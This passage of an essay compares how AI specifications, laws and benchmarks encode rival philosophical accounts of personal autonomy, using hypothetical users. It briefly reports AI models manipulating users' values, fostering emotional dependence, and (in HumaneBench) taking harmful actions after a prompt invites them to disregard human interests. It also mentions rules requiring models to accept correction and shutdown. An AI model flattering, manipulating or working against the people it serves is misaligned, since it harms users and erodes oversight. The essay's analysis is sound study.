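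In Ruth's case, this passage leads to almost exactly the same conclusion as the procedural account. So does the threshold view of capacity, which means the passage doesn't favour either account over the other. It does rule out acting against a person's actual answer on the basis of what they are predicted to endorse, or what an idealised version of them would endorse.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes an example of conflicting wishes in which a user who has asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now tells it to order a lava cake. Ordering it straight away and flatly refusing both break the rules. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether she would like to wait a little before deciding. In Frankfurt's terms, it asks because it can't tell which of her desires she wants to act on.

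Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model how to handle hard cases. The cake example is fairly easy, since the user can answer the question in a few seconds. It becomes harder if she answers "deliberate exception" every night for a month. Each answer is an actual endorsement, but together they look like the habit she wanted help with. Refusing the thirtieth cake would still override her, so the assistant would do better to mention the pattern and ask whether her original request stands.

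Petra would also get what she asks for. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a request conflicts with a skill the user has said she wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off. The user then chooses whether to hand over the work or do it with the model. The model mustn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. This rule covers the programmer who wanted to learn how his program fitted together, but not Petra, who never said she wanted to get better at planning her Sundays. On the skills view, her abilities matter whether or not she has said she wants to improve them.

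The new rules on memory come close to Christman's historical condition. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model has to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. If a user asks how it used what it knows about her, it must answer fully and accurately. Marta could therefore find out why the assistant mentioned the wedding, but only if she thought to ask, and people rarely ask about an influence they haven't noticed.

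Giving Leila *one-sided validation* would break another of the new edition's defaults. According to Newsroom America, the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a particular perspective. It shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks Leila wants to hear, but it could argue her side if she asked. A procedural theorist can accept this because Leila would know what she was getting, but a relational theorist would object that she still hasn't heard from her sister.

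### Which older rules survive

The Spec still has five levels of authority, and Mowshowitz found its "red lines" unchanged. The red lines are OpenAI's broadest commitments, and in the 2025 edition they included not letting anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Nearly every account of autonomy condemns manipulation, so this commitment doesn't show which account OpenAI assumes.

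OpenAI moved the rule on limiting side effects from root level to user level. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the model needs a user's explicit and specific permission before it imposes a much larger burden on her than her request implies. The Under-18 Principles, which used to have a chapter of their own, now come under minimising harm. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct or stop it.

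OpenAI has removed most of the Spec's guidance on style, including the instructions to be warm and to "love humanity", and intends users' preferences to replace it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat loving humanity as a matter of style. Still, removing the guidance makes the Spec more content-neutral.

Henrik's case depends on what happened to the rule on real-world ties. The guidance on relationships now appears under human agency. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should encourage a user's involvement with other people as far as this fits the user's goals, and shouldn't become a substitute for them. Newsroom America describes the new principles on supporting agency as defaults. If the guidance on relationships is one of these defaults, Henrik can tell the model to stop mentioning his chess club, and OpenAI has replaced a relational rule with a largely procedural one. If the root-level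 rule of 2025 still applies alongside the new guidance, he can't, and the Spec is still divided.

Press coverage of the new edition doesn't settle whether the rule is a default that users can override. The reference to the user's goals makes this more likely, because it would be odd to let users' goals limit a rule they can't override.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and the EU

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its independence and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

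Human control over an AI system is different from a person's control over her own life. An assistant that stops when told to can still flatter Leila until then. Human control does help Petra, who can take back her decisions only if the assistant gives them up. But it also matters who has that control. If a company switched off the companion that Henrik talks to every evening, humans would have controlled the AI throughout, but by Oshana's standard Henrik would still have had too little power. The rules that THE Journal describes don't favour any of the accounts.

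Anthropic's constitution is harder to test. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the new Spec has, if anything, widened the contrast. Anyone can check what a rule implies for Petra's request, but good character leaves more to judgment, because a wise and kind adviser might respect her choice or gently try to talk her out of it. Researchers would have to give the model many requests like Petra's, with varied reasons and circumstances, to find out which account of autonomy such a document leads to in practice.

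Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than a specification, is unusually precise about what manipulation does to a person. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the impairment leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

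This is a capacity-based test. In Marta's case, a court would have to decide whether the missing facts impaired her ability to make an informed decision, whether she would otherwise have kept to her refusal, and whether numb fingers are a significant harm to a cellist. The wording makes no exception for people who are content with the result. Henrik and Petra would probably fall outside the ban, because they know what they are doing. If Petra's skills fade over several years, a court may have no single decision to examine.

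Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. That ban doesn't mention informed decisions, so it could protect someone who understood what was happening to her but found it hard to resist. But it applies only where significant harm is involved, and loneliness isn't on its list of vulnerabilities, so a lawyer for Henrik would have to rely on his age or social situation.

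### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers who test assistants also have to decide what counts as supporting a person's autonomy. *HumanAgencyBench*, from September 2025, measures six tendencies. It uses language models to write and check messages from imaginary users, and to score the assistants' replies. Most of the tendencies fit one account better than the others.

| What the benchmark rewards | Account it fits best | Reason |
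|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Procedural | The assistant finds out what the user actually wants |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Procedural, with a historical condition | Users' values don't come from hidden pressure |
| Correcting misinformation | Capacity-based, threshold view | Users understand what they are deciding |
| Deferring important decisions | Relational, as in Oshana | Users keep power over what shapes their lives |
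| Encouraging learning | Capacity-based, skills view | Users get better at doing things themselves |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Relational | The assistant doesn't take the place of other people |

*HumanAgencyBench* reports that the assistants it tested gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers and between the six tendencies it measured. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the worst at avoiding value manipulation. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores don't describe current assistants, but they show that an assistant can do well by one account of autonomy and badly by another.

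That makes an overall score hard to interpret. Suppose one assistant scores nine out of ten for clarifying questions and three for encouraging learning, while another has the reverse scores. Their averages are the same, but the first would probably check which decisions Petra wants to keep and then make the rest, while the second would try to teach her to plan. Which one better supports her autonomy depends on the theory. Developers could report the six scores separately or explain their choice of weights.

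Newer benchmarks focus on skills. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* introduces the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, which checks conversations about mental health for signs that an assistant answers too quickly, solves too much or guides too strongly. It scores the user's situation as well as the reply, which is sensible because a direct answer that helps someone in a crisis might discourage another user from working out what she feels. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* uses realistic multi-turn conversations and cites deskilling and over-reliance among the harms researchers associate with model behavior. Like *HumanAgencyBench*, these tests measure what the assistant does, so finding out whether users' skills declined would require a study that followed them.

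In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing of future models. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In an automated evaluation of emotional reliance that used deliberately difficult conversations, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

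OpenAI's aim was largely relational. Its definition separated healthy engagement from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Henrik's engagement is probably healthy if his daughter visits every Sunday and he still sees his friends, but it isn't if he has dropped them all for his companion, even if he sincerely approves of the change. The 97% figure shows that the model usually followed OpenAI's policy in these conversations. It doesn't measure whether anyone became less dependent, or whether a user who had chosen to depend on ChatGPT was better off when it pointed him towards other people.

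### One account, several or none

The simplest reading is that each document rests on one account. Article 5's main ban fits this reading well, and the current Model Spec fits it better than its five broad values would suggest. An assistant following the Spec gives Ruth the facts and then does as she says, considers Petra's skills only if she has made them a concern, and writes Leila a one-sided argument as long as she asks for it openly. These are all procedural verdicts. One could also call the Spec capacity-based, since a capable adult's decision stands on the threshold view too. But the questions about cake and the rules on explaining personalisation go further than a test of understanding requires, and a procedural account explains them better.

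That reading doesn't fit the rules of 2025, which seem to have used different accounts for different topics. They were procedural about work and opinions, relational about companionship, and closest to the skills view about break-ups. There can be good reasons for this. Emotional dependence may build up over months without any single message looking worrying, whereas a tobacco company's business plan doesn't threaten its author's autonomy at all. But topics overlap. A woman who asks whether to leave her job and join her husband's firm is asking about both her career and her marriage. An assistant that gives opinions about careers but withholds them about relationships needs some further principle to answer her.

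Alternatively, the documents may avoid the question by setting rules for conduct. An assistant can follow a rule against leaving out facts to steer people without any theory of what those people would lose. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes rules of this kind. Under these rules, an adviser should raise new considerations more readily when more is at stake and the user is likely to be receptive. It should disagree directly, without lecturing, and then help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user.

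Rules about conduct can avoid the dispute over autonomy only where the accounts agree on what the assistant should do. On nearly every theory, Marta is owed the missing facts, so a developer can protect her without choosing one. But whether a rule has the assistant decide for Petra or refuse to, some theorists will accept it and others won't. Forethought's advice to help despite disagreeing also takes a side in such cases, that of the procedural accounts.

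OpenAI's rules therefore mixed different accounts of autonomy in 2025 and are now mostly procedural, unless the old rule on real-world ties still applies to Henrik. Many rules in both editions are compatible with any of the accounts, which may be why so few people noticed the change.

### Whether a specification can be neutral

A developer might, on principle, want to avoid choosing an account of autonomy. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) maintains that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made changes where they didn't. But people can agree on a rule for different reasons. A nun and a trader may both want an assistant that doesn't hide facts from them, though they would describe a self-governed life very differently.

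The power of these companies strengthens the case. Philosophers have argued about autonomy for fifty years without settling it, and a company that builds one side's answer into its product applies it to hundreds of millions of people who never heard the argument. OpenAI gives a related reason for having models follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. It values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own views.

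The chain of command also lets a developer leave the choice between accounts of autonomy to the companies that build products on its model. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, the company behind a tutoring product tells the model to give a student hints and not solutions. The student tells the model to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, but it keeps giving hints. That company has chosen the skills view, and a company that sells to busy professionals could choose the opposite. But these companies rank above the user, whose only say may be which product to use.

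Critics reply that nobody can build a neutral assistant. ForkLog quotes the HumaneBench researchers, who test whether models protect people's well-being and argue that such systems "either support human flourishing or work against it". The 15 models they tested behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% began to take harmful actions after a simple prompt invited them to disregard human interests. Prompts asking them to be helpful improved their results by an average of 16%. These findings show that a short instruction can change a model's behaviour considerably, so whoever writes the default instructions has real influence. They don't show that every reply must either support flourishing or work against it, and some replies, such as a recipe for lentil soup, do neither.

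A better argument is that relying on users' preferences also has predictable effects. OpenAI now expects those preferences to determine most of the model's style. But users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations highly, and *Who's in Charge?* found that such conversations had become more common over time. A model that learned its style from what users like might give Leila the validation she enjoyed. The default of objectivity guards against some of this, and OpenAI had to impose it because users' approval might not have produced it.

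A developer can also be neutral between ways of life without being neutral between accounts of autonomy. If it lets people switch off every protection, it treats the nun and the trader alike but favors Frankfurt's account over Oshana's, because Frankfurt would recommend that the user's own choice always prevail. The objection therefore succeeds against a developer that claims to take no position on autonomy, but not against one that only claims not to tell people how to live.

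Since a developer has to choose some defaults, it could publish its reason for each one and the share of users who change it. It could also compare how much harm each possible default would do if it were wrong. For example, if an assistant suggests once that Henrik go back to his chess club and he isn't interested, he can tell it not to raise the subject again, but if it never mentions the club, he may not notice that he has stopped seeing his friends until they have stopped inviting him.
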